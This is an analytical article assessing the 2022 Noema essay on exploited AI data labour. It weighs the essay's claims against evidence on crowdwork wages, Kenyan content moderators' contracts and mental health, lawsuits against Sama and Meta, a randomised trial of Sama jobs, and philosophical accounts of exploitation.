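# The exploited labor behind AI as a critique of existential-risk priorities

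## What the 2022 essay argues

Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru published the essay *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine Noema on 13 October 2022. It describes the low-paid work that artificial intelligence (AI) relies on, such as labelling pictures and screening violent videos. They argue that companies exploit these workers, and that talk of sentient or superintelligent machines draws public attention away from them. Gebru later made the second argument in criticizing people who work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

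All three authors belonged to the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, which Gebru founded and directs. Gebru, a computer scientist, had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and lost that job for raising ethical concerns about AI, according to the radio station KQED's page on the essay, *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*. Williams had driven delivery vans for Amazon and organised drivers there. Miceli had done research alongside data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. They acknowledged their own stake in the matter.

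The essay responds to news coverage of a Google engineer's claim that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, that is, capable of experience. The claim even reached Stephen Colbert's television audience. Williams and her co-authors saw this as typical of the AI stories that news outlets pick up, and set out to describe the workers such stories leave out.

### Why deep learning needed cheap labels

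Most current AI systems learn from examples. To train a program to recognise cats, engineers need many pictures already labelled as showing a cat or not. During training, the program's settings change step by step until its answers mostly match the labels. Adding such labels to images, text or sound is called data annotation. An annotator might draw a box around each pedestrian in a street scene, or judge whether a sentence is angry. Some tasks also require people to supply the data. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, mention workers who record themselves reading aloud or upload selfies and photographs of their own rooms.

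The 2022 essay explains the demand for this work through the history of one dataset. About fifteen years earlier, deep learning (training neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations) had been an academic curiosity. In 2009 Jia Deng and collaborators released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labelled images. They took the pictures from the internet and had people label them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where anyone could post small tasks for strangers to do for a few cents each. Amazon's motto for the service was "artificial artificial intelligence". Work that a client splits up and offers online in this way is called crowdwork. The essay illustrates its appeal with arithmetic. If a thousand people each label a thousand images at the same time, they get through a million, at a price a university could afford.

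ImageNet then became the basis of a yearly contest in image recognition. In 2012 a deep-learning program, AlexNet, beat every rival by a wide margin, and companies adopted the method, which needed large amounts of labelled data. The authors leave out the large part that faster processors played in that result, but they are right on their main point, that the method was of little use without labels and that crowdwork made labels cheap.

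The market has since grown well beyond Mechanical Turk. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes open microwork platforms from companies dedicated to labelling data, and notes that some labelling for language models now requires expert knowledge. Content moderators do related work. They review users' posts and remove those that break a platform's rules, and their decisions can serve as training data for automated filters. The authors call all such labour behind apparently automatic services "ghost work", a term they borrow from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri.

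### The argument in five claims

The essay runs its points together, as a magazine piece may. Taken apart, they come to five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. AI depends on a large workforce that companies pay badly and watch closely.
2. The treatment of these workers is exploitation.
3. Sentient or superintelligent machines are far from reality, and talk of them distracts the public from the workers.
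4. Ending the exploitation would slow the spread of harmful AI.
5. Support for workers who organise across borders should therefore be at the centre of AI ethics.

The 2022 essay never defines exploitation. It comes closest in a passage on recruitment, which describes how companies seek out refugees, prisoners and others with few job options, usually through contractors. The essay favors more employers hiring people from these groups, but objects to doing so "in a predatory manner, with no protections". A year later, Williams and Miceli rejected the idea that $2 an hour is fair where living costs are low, and argued that pay should depend on the nature of the work and the value it produces. By that standard, even the best job available locally can be exploitative, so evidence that workers gain from these jobs will not settle claim 2 by itself.

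Claim 3 has two halves, and neither supports the other. Talk of superintelligence could crowd out labour reporting even if superintelligence is near, and could have no effect on that reporting even if superintelligence is a fantasy. The essay also treats sentience and superintelligence as one idea, but a machine might outperform people at every task and feel nothing. The usual arguments for existential risk concern what a system can do and what it pursues, not whether it has experiences, so showing that a chatbot is not sentient does not weaken them. The essay's evidence for distraction is the amount of coverage that one engineer's claim received. It does not address whether any of that attention would otherwise have gone to data workers.

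Claim 4 rests on labor costs. The essay argues that if companies could not exploit workers "from Kenya to the U.S.", harmful products would be less profitable and would spread more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on labor's share of a product's cost, and the essay gives no figure. More expensive labeling would also affect products that aren't harmful, for example by raising costs for a hospital that wanted annotated scans.

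Claim 5 is the practical one. The authors complain that researchers in ethical AI have mostly worked on "debiasing" data and making models fair and transparent, and ask them to plan research with workers and support organising. Their model is Turkopticon, a site by Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman on which crowdworkers rate the people who hire them. They also want well-paid engineers to side with the low-paid, since companies are slower to punish staff whom competitors would quickly hire. Their example shows that this protection is limited. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at Amazon, helped lead a climate campaign among its office staff. More than 8,700 employees signed the campaign's open letter in 2019, and by the group's count over 3,000 walked out later that year. Amazon dismissed both women only after the campaign invited office workers to hear a panel of warehouse workers.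 The US labour board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

Claim 5 does not depend on claims 3 and 4. If the work is exploitative and organising improves it, that is a reason to support organising, whatever the public hears about superintelligence. The essay uses the distraction claim to explain why so few people had taken up the cause.

### The figures

The essay cites a wage of $1.46 an hour after tax, a figure from *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022). That TIME investigation was based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on payslips, contracts and company emails. Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour at the Nairobi office of Sama, a California outsourcing company that moderated Facebook content. Colleagues from other African countries, who got a relocation bonus, took home about $2.20. Sama replied that it paid moderators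 three times the Kenyan minimum wage.

The $1.46 figure was a moderator's wage, though the essay cites it in a passage about the workers behind AI in general. It was also out of date by the time the essay appeared. In March 2022, two weeks after the investigation came out, TIME reported a raise that brought the lowest take-home pay for Facebook moderators at Sama to about $2.20 an hour. Outsourced Facebook moderators in the United States typically started at $18 an hour.

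The same investigation is the source for the claim that Sama used surveillance software to make moderators judge each video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing it was. Perrigo mentions a 50-second deadline, but his fuller account describes an average time per video, which managers checked each week against a target that could vary between 36 and 70 seconds. A moderator could therefore spend longer on one video by spending less time on others. Facebook's guidelines let moderators pass a video after watching fifteen seconds of it if the title, comments and thumbnail looked innocent and nobody had flagged it. Moderators were still under pressure. An average of 50 seconds per video amounts to nearly 580 decisions in eight hours, and at least 84% of a moderator's decisions had to be correct. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that it asks contractors to let moderators take the time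 they need.

The essay cites a rate of 18.3 injuries per 100 Amazon drivers in 2021, up nearly 40% in a year. The figure comes from *The Worst Mile* (2022) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four labour unions. The center has an interest in the result, but it used injury records that employers file with the US workplace safety regulator. It found records for only 201 of the roughly 2,000 small contractors that deliver for Amazon, so the sample could be misleading. The rate for delivery companies other than Amazon was 7.6. If contractors are of similar size, the missing nine tenths would need a rate of about 6.4, roughly a third of the rate in the sample, to bring Amazon's whole network down to that level, which is possible but unlikely. The 40% rise is less reliable, because Amazon had relaxed some quotas during the pandemic and 2020 was, by the center's own account, an unusually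 safe year. The comparison with the parcel company UPS, a rate "nearly 50% higher", also refers to 2020. The Columbian's *Amazon delivery drivers are injured more often than the company's warehouse workers* reports 13.3 injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's contractors and 9 at UPS.

The essay says data labellers make an average of $1.77 per task, and contrasts this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that labelling companies raise from investors. But the $1.77 figure doesn't show how well labellers are paid, because the essay does not say how long the tasks took. The rate would be about $21 an hour if a task took five minutes, and $1.77 an hour if it took an hour.

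Calculating hourly wages from piece rates requires knowing how long tasks take. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. They found a median wage of about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. At the median wage, a $1.77 task would take 53 minutes. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying clients posted much more of the work, and the results depend on how one counts unpaid time. This study supports claim 1 far better than the $1.77 figure does.

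The essay also cites MMC Ventures, a London investment firm that looked at 2,830 European AI start-ups and found that 40% made no meaningful use of AI. It mentions this finding next to start-ups that hire people to impersonate chatbots, and in 2023 Williams and Miceli read the finding as a sign of how common such hidden labour is. It may not be, because while some of the companies that make no real use of AI may have people secretly doing the work, others may just sell ordinary software.

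### Three groups of workers

The essay's "army" of workers consists of three groups with quite different connections to AI. Annotators and other crowdworkers make training data, and claim 1 is literally true of them. Moderators work mainly to keep a platform usable, and their decisions produce training data as a by-product. Amazon's drivers and warehouse staff are managed by automated systems. Scanners and cameras time warehouse workers at each task. An app scores drivers on their driving, while the delivery schedule is so tight that fastening a seat belt at every stop, 90 to 300 times a day, is enough to put a driver behind. Williams and many of her colleagues buckled the belt behind their backs so that the system would register it as worn.

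The authors connect this last group to the building of AI by suggesting that footage and scanner data from these workers may train the robots and self-driving vans that replace them. They present this as a reasonable fear, and write that workers had suspected unwanted uses of their data before and that Amazon had denied such uses.

The difference between annotators and drivers matters for claim 4. Paying annotators more makes AI more expensive to build, but paying drivers more makes driverless vans more attractive to buy, which might speed up automation. The difference also matters for the evidence, because an injury rate among drivers shows what automated management can do to people but isn't evidence of how annotators live.

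### From science fiction to existential risk

The essay does not use the words "existential risk" or name any researcher or organisation that works on the subject. It criticises "The Terminator" and other films, news outlets that repeat stories about thinking machines, and executives who dream of a workforce without salaries. Read by itself, the essay is a complaint about press coverage and corporate publicity.

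Within two months, Gebru took on a wider target. Her Wired op-ed of 30 November 2022, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* lists among related writing, was titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat existential risk from AI as a priority. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Gebru and three co-authors from an earlier paper on the dangers of language models replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and that regulation should aim at transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They called the institute longtermist, meaning that it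 gives great weight to the far future, and warned against being distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres broadened the criticism in a paper on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies, seven movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements drive the race to build human-level AI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics; Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. On labour, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that emphasis on existential risk lets AI companies pose as guardians of humanity's future and escape responsibility for harm to workers and users. This claim about corporate accountability could be true even if no reader had ever lost interest in data workers, whereas the 2022 Noema essay's claim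 was about what the public notices.

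## What interviews, surveys and company records show about the work

Claim 1 is that AI depends on a large workforce that companies pay badly and watch closely. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri 2019), the book from which the 2022 essay took the term "ghost work", is a good place to start testing the claim. Gray and Suri, both researchers at Microsoft, spent five years studying people in the United States and India who did small tasks online. They held more than 200 interviews and gathered tens of thousands of survey responses, according to Matt Bodie's review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars. The workers used four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and a similar site that Microsoft runs for its own projects.

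### Automation's last mile

*Ghost Work* gives the example of an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file, so Uber's software flags his account and sends both pictures to a crowdwork platform. A worker in Hyderabad has a limited time to judge whether they show the same man. If she answers too late, or a reviewer rejects her answer, she isn't paid and has no real way to complain. Gray and Suri write that such checks decided one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, about 13,000 a day, without the passengers knowing.

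They call this pattern the "paradox of automation's last mile". The last mile is the gap between what software can do and what a service needs, and companies fill it with people. When the software improves enough to close the gap, companies attempt something harder and a new gap opens, so automation keeps creating the kind of work it was meant to abolish. The fieldwork is good evidence that this gap existed on four platforms in the 2010s. The book's further claim that people will always be needed to fill it is a forecast, which interviews cannot confirm.

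The workers faced hardships that clients did not see. They spent unpaid hours looking for tasks, checking whether a client was honest and teaching themselves what the task required. Software could cut off their accounts or withhold their pay, with no appeal. Joan, who sorted photos that social media users had flagged as offensive, made about $40 in a ten-hour day, even after years of practice. Kala, an electrical engineer by training who worked from her bedroom in Bangalore, usually couldn't find more than 15 hours of tasks a week.

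Many workers still had reasons to value the work. One worker, Joan, could do it at home while she looked after her 81-year-old mother. Clients could not see a worker's sex, race or disability, which made it harder for them to discriminate. Some people tried a platform once and left, while others worked full time or more and did most of the tasks. An average over everyone with an account is therefore a poor guide to the experience of those who lived on the income. Gray and Suri themselves describe on-demand employment as "neither inherently good nor bad".

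Their remedies include letting workers carry their ratings from one platform to another, a code of good conduct for platforms and clients, and benefits that do not depend on having an employer. They also want a new legal definition of employment, though Bodie finds that proposal frustratingly vague. According to Harvard Law School's account of a public talk, Gray put universal healthcare first among the things staff at large technology companies should demand.

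The book is about the future of work, not existential risk. Its introduction mentions Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's alarm about AI only to argue that headlines about robots hide how many automated jobs still need people. It therefore supports claim 1, but not the charge that concern about extinction draws attention away from workers.

Interviews also cannot establish what a typical worker earns. The task logs that Hara and colleagues analysed are better evidence of typical pay, and they show a median of about $2 an hour, half of what Joan made. The logs came from workers on one platform who had installed a browser plug-in, and they cover 2014 to 2017, so they are out of date. More recent figures come from Kenya, where outsourcing companies hire moderators and annotators on monthly salaries.

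### What the contracts contained

Some of these companies did not give workers copies of what they had signed. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used European privacy law to seek copies. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can apply to people outside Europe if the organisation is established in Europe. Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company, has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Between November 2024 and March 2025, five former employees sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied. After repeated letters, four of the five people received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their non-disclosure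 agreements.

Teleperformance hired two of the workers as customer service representatives, though both moderated content. One of them heard when hired that the job was only translation. Sama gave one worker a job description that did not use the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. Teleperformance workers were contracted for 45 to 48 hours a week. Supervisors assigned their shifts, and managers could ask for more hours. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for a week, then for three months.

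Teleperformance paid one of the two workers 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $230), or less than $1.20 an hour before tax. Sama paid 60,000 shillings including an allowance, or about $2.35 an hour at the same exchange rate. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and bound workers for five years after they left.

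In the replies, Teleperformance also acknowledged that it had kept attendance records, camera footage, building access logs and browsing histories, and said it deleted them some time after an employee left.

Five people are too few to represent a workforce, and these five were co-researchers on the study who had already criticised their employers in public. This is less of a problem for contracts than it would be for a survey, because a worker's opinions can't change a contract's wording, and employers tend to use the same wording for many staff. But contracts record only what an employer may do, so the clause on extra hours does not show how often managers used it.

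### How contractors stand between workers and AI companies

In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) identified 17 companies that supply data work, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. They drew on company websites and the knowledge of African Content Moderators Union members. The map probably overstates how widely the work is spread, because many of these firms also run call centres and some of their offices may do no data work. The evidence that clients are mostly North American and European is also limited, because the researchers had client data for only seven firms.

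The map is more useful for showing how the arrangement works. An AI or social media company signs a contract with an outsourcing firm, which hires and disciplines the workers. The client decides what work to buy and when to stop, and can end hundreds of jobs without dismissing anyone itself. Firms also change names, as when Majorel became part of Teleperformance, which makes it harder to trace who employed whom. Workers also disagree about who their employer was. When the researchers asked 68 of them which company was named in their contract, 15 chose Facebook or Meta, and most of those 15 also chose an outsourcing firm.

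In a survey of 81 workers, 58 answered a question about pay, and 34 of them earned between $251 and $500 a month. The paper reports that 72% earned $500 or less, but this leaves out five people who earned under $100. Including them raises the share to 81%. Average monthly earnings in Kenya are about $590. Of the respondents, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, and 61% said they actually worked more than eight. Low pay, emotional stress and fear of reprisal for speaking up were each a problem for more than four in five respondents.

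The union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, 83% of respondents were out of work, and nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya. Only three respondents worked solely as data labellers. The survey therefore describes former Nairobi moderators with some connection to a union, and people who left contentedly may never have seen it. Its findings on pay and insecurity are more credible because they match the contracts.

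These sources provide much less evidence on whether the word "large" in claim 1 is accurate. Gray and Suri cite an estimate that 20 million American adults earned money from on-demand tasks in 2015, but that figure includes work unrelated to AI. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa.

### Moderators' mental health

A survey that reaches most of the moderators at one company avoids some of these problems. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at an international entertainment company, about 80% of those it employed. The questionnaire included the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress over the past week with a total score from 0 to 40. They found moderate to severe distress in 24.4% of the moderators. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a sample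 of the general population.

The 29% of moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This is consistent with the content causing harm, but moderators were asked how often they saw content they found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more of it distressing. The survey was also conducted only once, so it missed anyone who had quit because of the work. However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

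An earlier anonymous online survey by the same research group found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of respondents. Anyone who saw the link could answer, and moderators harmed by the job had more reason to. If distressed moderators were twice as likely to respond, a true rate of 21% would show up as about 35%. Self-selection may therefore explain some of the gap between the two surveys, but the samples also differed in age, sex, location and time in the job, so the size of the gap does not show how large the self-selection effect was.

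Neither figure should be applied to moderators at Kenyan contractors. The 2025 sample included nobody in Africa, and the largest group in the earlier sample was in Europe. The entertainment company offered its moderators counselling designed for their work, and 44% of them saw distressing content less than once a month or never. People who screened violent videos for Facebook in Nairobi worked in very different conditions, and their rate of distress could well be higher.

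Evidence from employers has its own bias. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), who worked at the outsourcing company TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators. All had access to a resilience training programme. Secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering, did not rise significantly over roughly a year, while burnout rose slightly. But the study had no comparison group, and only 131 of the 311 remained at the last measurement. The researchers could not tell whether the others had left the company or just stopped answering.

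### The lawsuits in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, went to court in May 2022 over conditions at Sama. In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued, arguing that Meta was also responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, 2026). A 2024 suit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators (Shopifreaks, *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm*, 2026). Another 30 moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, and one of them accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who stepped out of line (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). These are allegations, and people who join a lawsuit are not a representative sample, so the suits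 can't be used to estimate how common trauma is.

Kenyan courts have ruled for the moderators at least twice. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that they could sue Meta in Kenya, but it did not rule on their allegations. By May 2026 the country's labour court had also ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in a case against Meta and Sama, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. It is unclear from that brief notice, which omits the court's grounds, which allegations, if any, the court accepted.

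In a statement that appears in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Sama says its staff received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, at first found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but fell to three in the next assessment. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the central dispute is whether Meta is responsible for the moderators, whom it never formally employed.

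Sama told creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Moderators who win against Sama may therefore collect little, which leaves Meta as the only defendant able to pay large damages.

### The workers behind ChatGPT's safety filter

Sama also worked for OpenAI. In January 2023 TIME reported that about three dozen of Sama's Kenyan workers had labelled passages of text describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such text from ChatGPT's users and remove it from training data. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said that the number was 70, that workers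 could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Four workers told TIME that the job had left them mentally scarred.

The case complicates the essay's picture of harmful products that spread because labour is cheap. Here cheap labour was used to make a product less harmful. The harm was abusive text that users might see now, which concerns both AI ethics and AI safety. Someone has to read such text before a filter can be trained to catch it. That does not justify the pay or the lack of support, and a commitment to safer models does not guarantee decent treatment for the people who help make them safe.

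### Data work in 2026

Much of the demand has since moved to people with specialist knowledge. As models improved, developers needed doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard problems and judge the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 of them and paid them over $85 an hour on average, or about $1.5 million a day in total. That is about $50 per person a day, which is well under an hour's work, so the high hourly rate does not mean a steady income.

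Models have also taken over some of the work of rating answers. Human raters used to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers trained models on those choices. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model makes some of these comparisons by following a written list of principles. The original version still used human ratings to teach the model to be helpful and replaced them only for judging harm, which would otherwise require workers to read abusive material.

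The older kind of work continues, though it can leave a country quickly. Scale AI, a large American data-labelling company, stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them, according to Tighanimine and colleagues. Meta still invested $14.3 billion in the company in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Sama stopped moderating for Meta in early 2023 and cut about 200 jobs, according to Criddle and Murgia's *Kenya* (2023), but it kept labelling data for the company. In 2026 its annotators in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses, which reportedly included bank cards, pornography and people in bathrooms, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta ended the contract in April, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, according to the American broadcaster WHIO. By then Meta's moderation work had reportedly gone to Teleperformance in Accra, according to the Kenyan technology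 blog Tech-ish.

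## Whether the jobs leave workers better off, and what better terms would change

Whether the jobs leave workers better off depends on what they would have done otherwise, so low pay and close surveillance do not show that workers would be better off without them. It is hard to learn what the alternative was by interviewing only people who took the jobs. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives an offer, so the people who don't receive one show what would have happened without it. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) report such a trial in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*.

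### The Nairobi trial

The participants were 1,115 young people, mostly from low-income parts of Nairobi, who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills, which ran five hours a day. The researchers randomly put 281 applicants in a control group without the course, and admitted 286 to the course without a referral to a job at Sama. The other 548 got the course and a referral, though they still had to pass Sama's interviews. The referral group was larger partly because Sama needed staff for a big contract and, for three months, insisted that every new trainee be eligible for a job. The researchers began interviewing participants in April 2017, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, and held the last interviews about two and a half years after a participant's first.

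By then the control group was earning an average of 13,440 shillings a month, counting people who earned nothing. The referral group earned 37% more. The gain was 26% for men and 60% for women; within the control group, women earned much less than men. The referral group's unemployment rate was about 10 percentage points below the control group's 30%, and its weekly hours of work were 22% higher. Training alone brought no significant lasting gain. After 16 months, people who had only taken the course were doing slightly worse than the control group on some measures. The researchers suspect that the course had raised their hopes of an office job and that they held out for one.

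These results compare everyone in each group, whether or not they took up the offer. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The researchers estimated that working there, apart from the effect of the course, added 4,932 shillings a month, but the margin of error included zero. Their estimates for employment and hours were clearer.

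The pandemic also somewhat inflated the headline figure. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya imposed its first restrictions, when Sama's staff could work from home and the control group's income had fallen. Among people interviewed earlier, the referral group earned 27% more than the control group, and its lead over people who had only taken the course was too small to distinguish from chance.

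The wage was close to the one the essay condemns. Sama's pay averaged $301 a month including benefits, and staff typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts, which comes to about $1.52 an hour. The essay's figure of $1.46 was take-home pay, without benefits, so these annotators may have taken home less. Yet Atkin and colleagues call the wage generous, at about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum. The economists compare it with what else a young person in Nairobi could earn, whereas the essay's comparison is with the six-figure salaries of AI researchers in Silicon Valley.

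Earnings were up 37% and hours were up 22%, so earnings per hour were up only about 12% (1.37 ÷ 1.22). This estimate is rough because it divides one group average by another, and both averages include people with no work. The pre-pandemic figures, 27% more earnings on 13% more hours, give nearly the same result. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having work or working more hours, and only a little from better hourly pay.

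Sama was a partner in the study and stood to benefit from a good result, though random assignment gave it little chance to select people likely to do well. Uneven response rates are a bigger problem for the 16-month survey, which reached 91% of the control group but only about 62% of the referral group, many of whom were at work when the interviewers called. About 85% of each group answered the final survey, so its results are more reliable.

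The trial is much less informative about psychological harm. Its main measure of wellbeing was life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and the referral group scored about half a point above the control group's 4.7. The referral group was also more likely to have savings and less likely to depend on money from relatives. The researchers report no measure of anxiety, depression or trauma. They describe the work as tagging and annotating images, classifying data and building datasets, and do not mention content moderation. Sama's closure of its moderation hub in 2023 affected around 3% of its staff, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya Meta closes East African content moderation hub run by Sama*, so probably few participants, if any, screened violent videos.

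### The terms of the jobs

Sama described its business as "impact sourcing", which means hiring disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, *AI & Society*, 2023) examined that description through visits to three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama had invited the researchers and arranged most of the interviews, which probably favoured the company. The researchers also spoke to current and former workers they had found independently.

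The researchers accept the trial's finding that the jobs raised incomes, and some workers told them that their wages had paid for study or cleared debts. Workers with experience elsewhere thought Sama one of the better employers in the business. But its pay sometimes fell below the living wage it had calculated for Kenya in 2022, which was 27,469 shillings a month, or about $201. One worker showed the researchers a payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings, and another said that newcomers started on 20,000, or $146. Over the trial's 198 hours, $146 comes to 74 cents an hour. A manager replied that everyone reached the living wage once Sama counted benefits and bonuses.

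Most of the Sama workers interviewed for Fairwork's research had contracts of one or three months, although managers had said that most employees might have yearly ones. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they could wait for months without pay. Software recorded when they were typing, idle or in the bathroom. Those who missed a target sometimes worked an extra unpaid hour, or five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. These findings predate the policy changes Sama made in response.

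None of this contradicts the trial, because a worker can earn more than she otherwise would and still not know whether she will have a job next week.

### Can a job that helps workers exploit them?

Some philosophers defend low-wage jobs because workers choose them. Matt Zwolinski, in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), argues that the choice deserves respect as an exercise of the worker's autonomy, and is evidence that she prefers the job to her alternatives. Outsiders who get rid of the job may therefore take away her best option. Leila Janah, Sama's founder, defended the company's wages by saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. That may be a reason against very large raises, but it doesn't show that any particular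 wage is fair.

The argument from choice works only if workers know what they are choosing and can safely object or leave. The Teleperformance moderator who expected a translation job did not know what the work would be. The lawyer Mercy Mutemi told Radio France Internationale (RFI) in September 2026 that the company recruited foreigners for their languages and lied to the immigration authorities, saying they had come for training. She said many therefore had no legal status and were afraid to complain in case the company used this against them. Teleperformance did not respond to RFI.

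Workers may be exploited even if their choice is free and informed. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one party can exploit another through a deal that both enter willingly and from which both gain. Suppose a driver finds a hiker stranded in the desert and asks $10,000 for a lift. The hiker gains by paying, but the price is still unfair. On this view, the trial cannot refute claim 2, because it measured what workers gained, not how the benefits were divided among them, Sama and its clients.

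Wertheimer's account doesn't establish claim 2 either. He held that a fair price is roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's particular predicament. The driver's price fails this test because rival drivers would have asked far less. But Sama's wages may well pass it, since one of its managers put them at 10 to 15% above the market rate for outsourcing work.

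The test may not be strict enough. Arets reports in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan data labeller, at first earned $10 to $20 an hour on Remotasks. Pay fell as more people joined, and he ended up working three hours for $2. Remotasks set its own rates, so this wasn't quite the market Wertheimer had in mind, but a competitive market can also produce very low wages when enough people are desperate for work. Williams and Miceli would reject such wages because they want pay to reflect the value the work produces. Their standard is harder to apply, since it's hard to say how much of a model's value comes from one label.

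Wertheimer also raised a puzzle. If a company hires people on unfair terms but still leaves them better off, it seems odd to judge it more harshly than a company that never hires them. One answer is that hiring people gives a company a duty to treat them fairly, which it doesn't owe to strangers. On that view, the remedy is better terms, not fewer jobs, which is also the 2022 essay's position.

Much of the essay's criticism therefore holds despite the trial's results. Workers can earn more and still face close surveillance and insecure contracts, and the trial did not test for trauma. Trauma also affects workers who are not moderators. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he had developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress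 disorder. The complaint about workers' share of the proceeds also holds. Under the OpenAI contract, Sama's workers took home 11 to 16% of the hourly price, although the rest was not all profit.

Richard Mathenge, a former team leader at Sama, makes the stronger charge in *Data Workers Organizing* that the work leaves people's lives "worse off". That may be true of many moderators, but it doesn't fit the trial's average result for people referred to annotation jobs.

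### What higher pay would cost

Claim 4 is that ending exploitation would slow the spread of harmful AI. The essay's first reason is that companies' "market calculations" would change. Suppose data labour makes up a share *s* of the cost of developing a system. If pay rises to *k* times its old level and nothing else changes, the total cost rises by a fraction *s*(*k* − 1). If *s* were 5%, for example, tripling pay would add 10% to the total cost.

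The value of *s* is hard to find. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributes 47–67% of the cost of developing the most advanced models to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. It does not list outsourced data work separately. It also estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise by 10% about every 40 days, so a single increase of that size would be unlikely to deter a leading developer.

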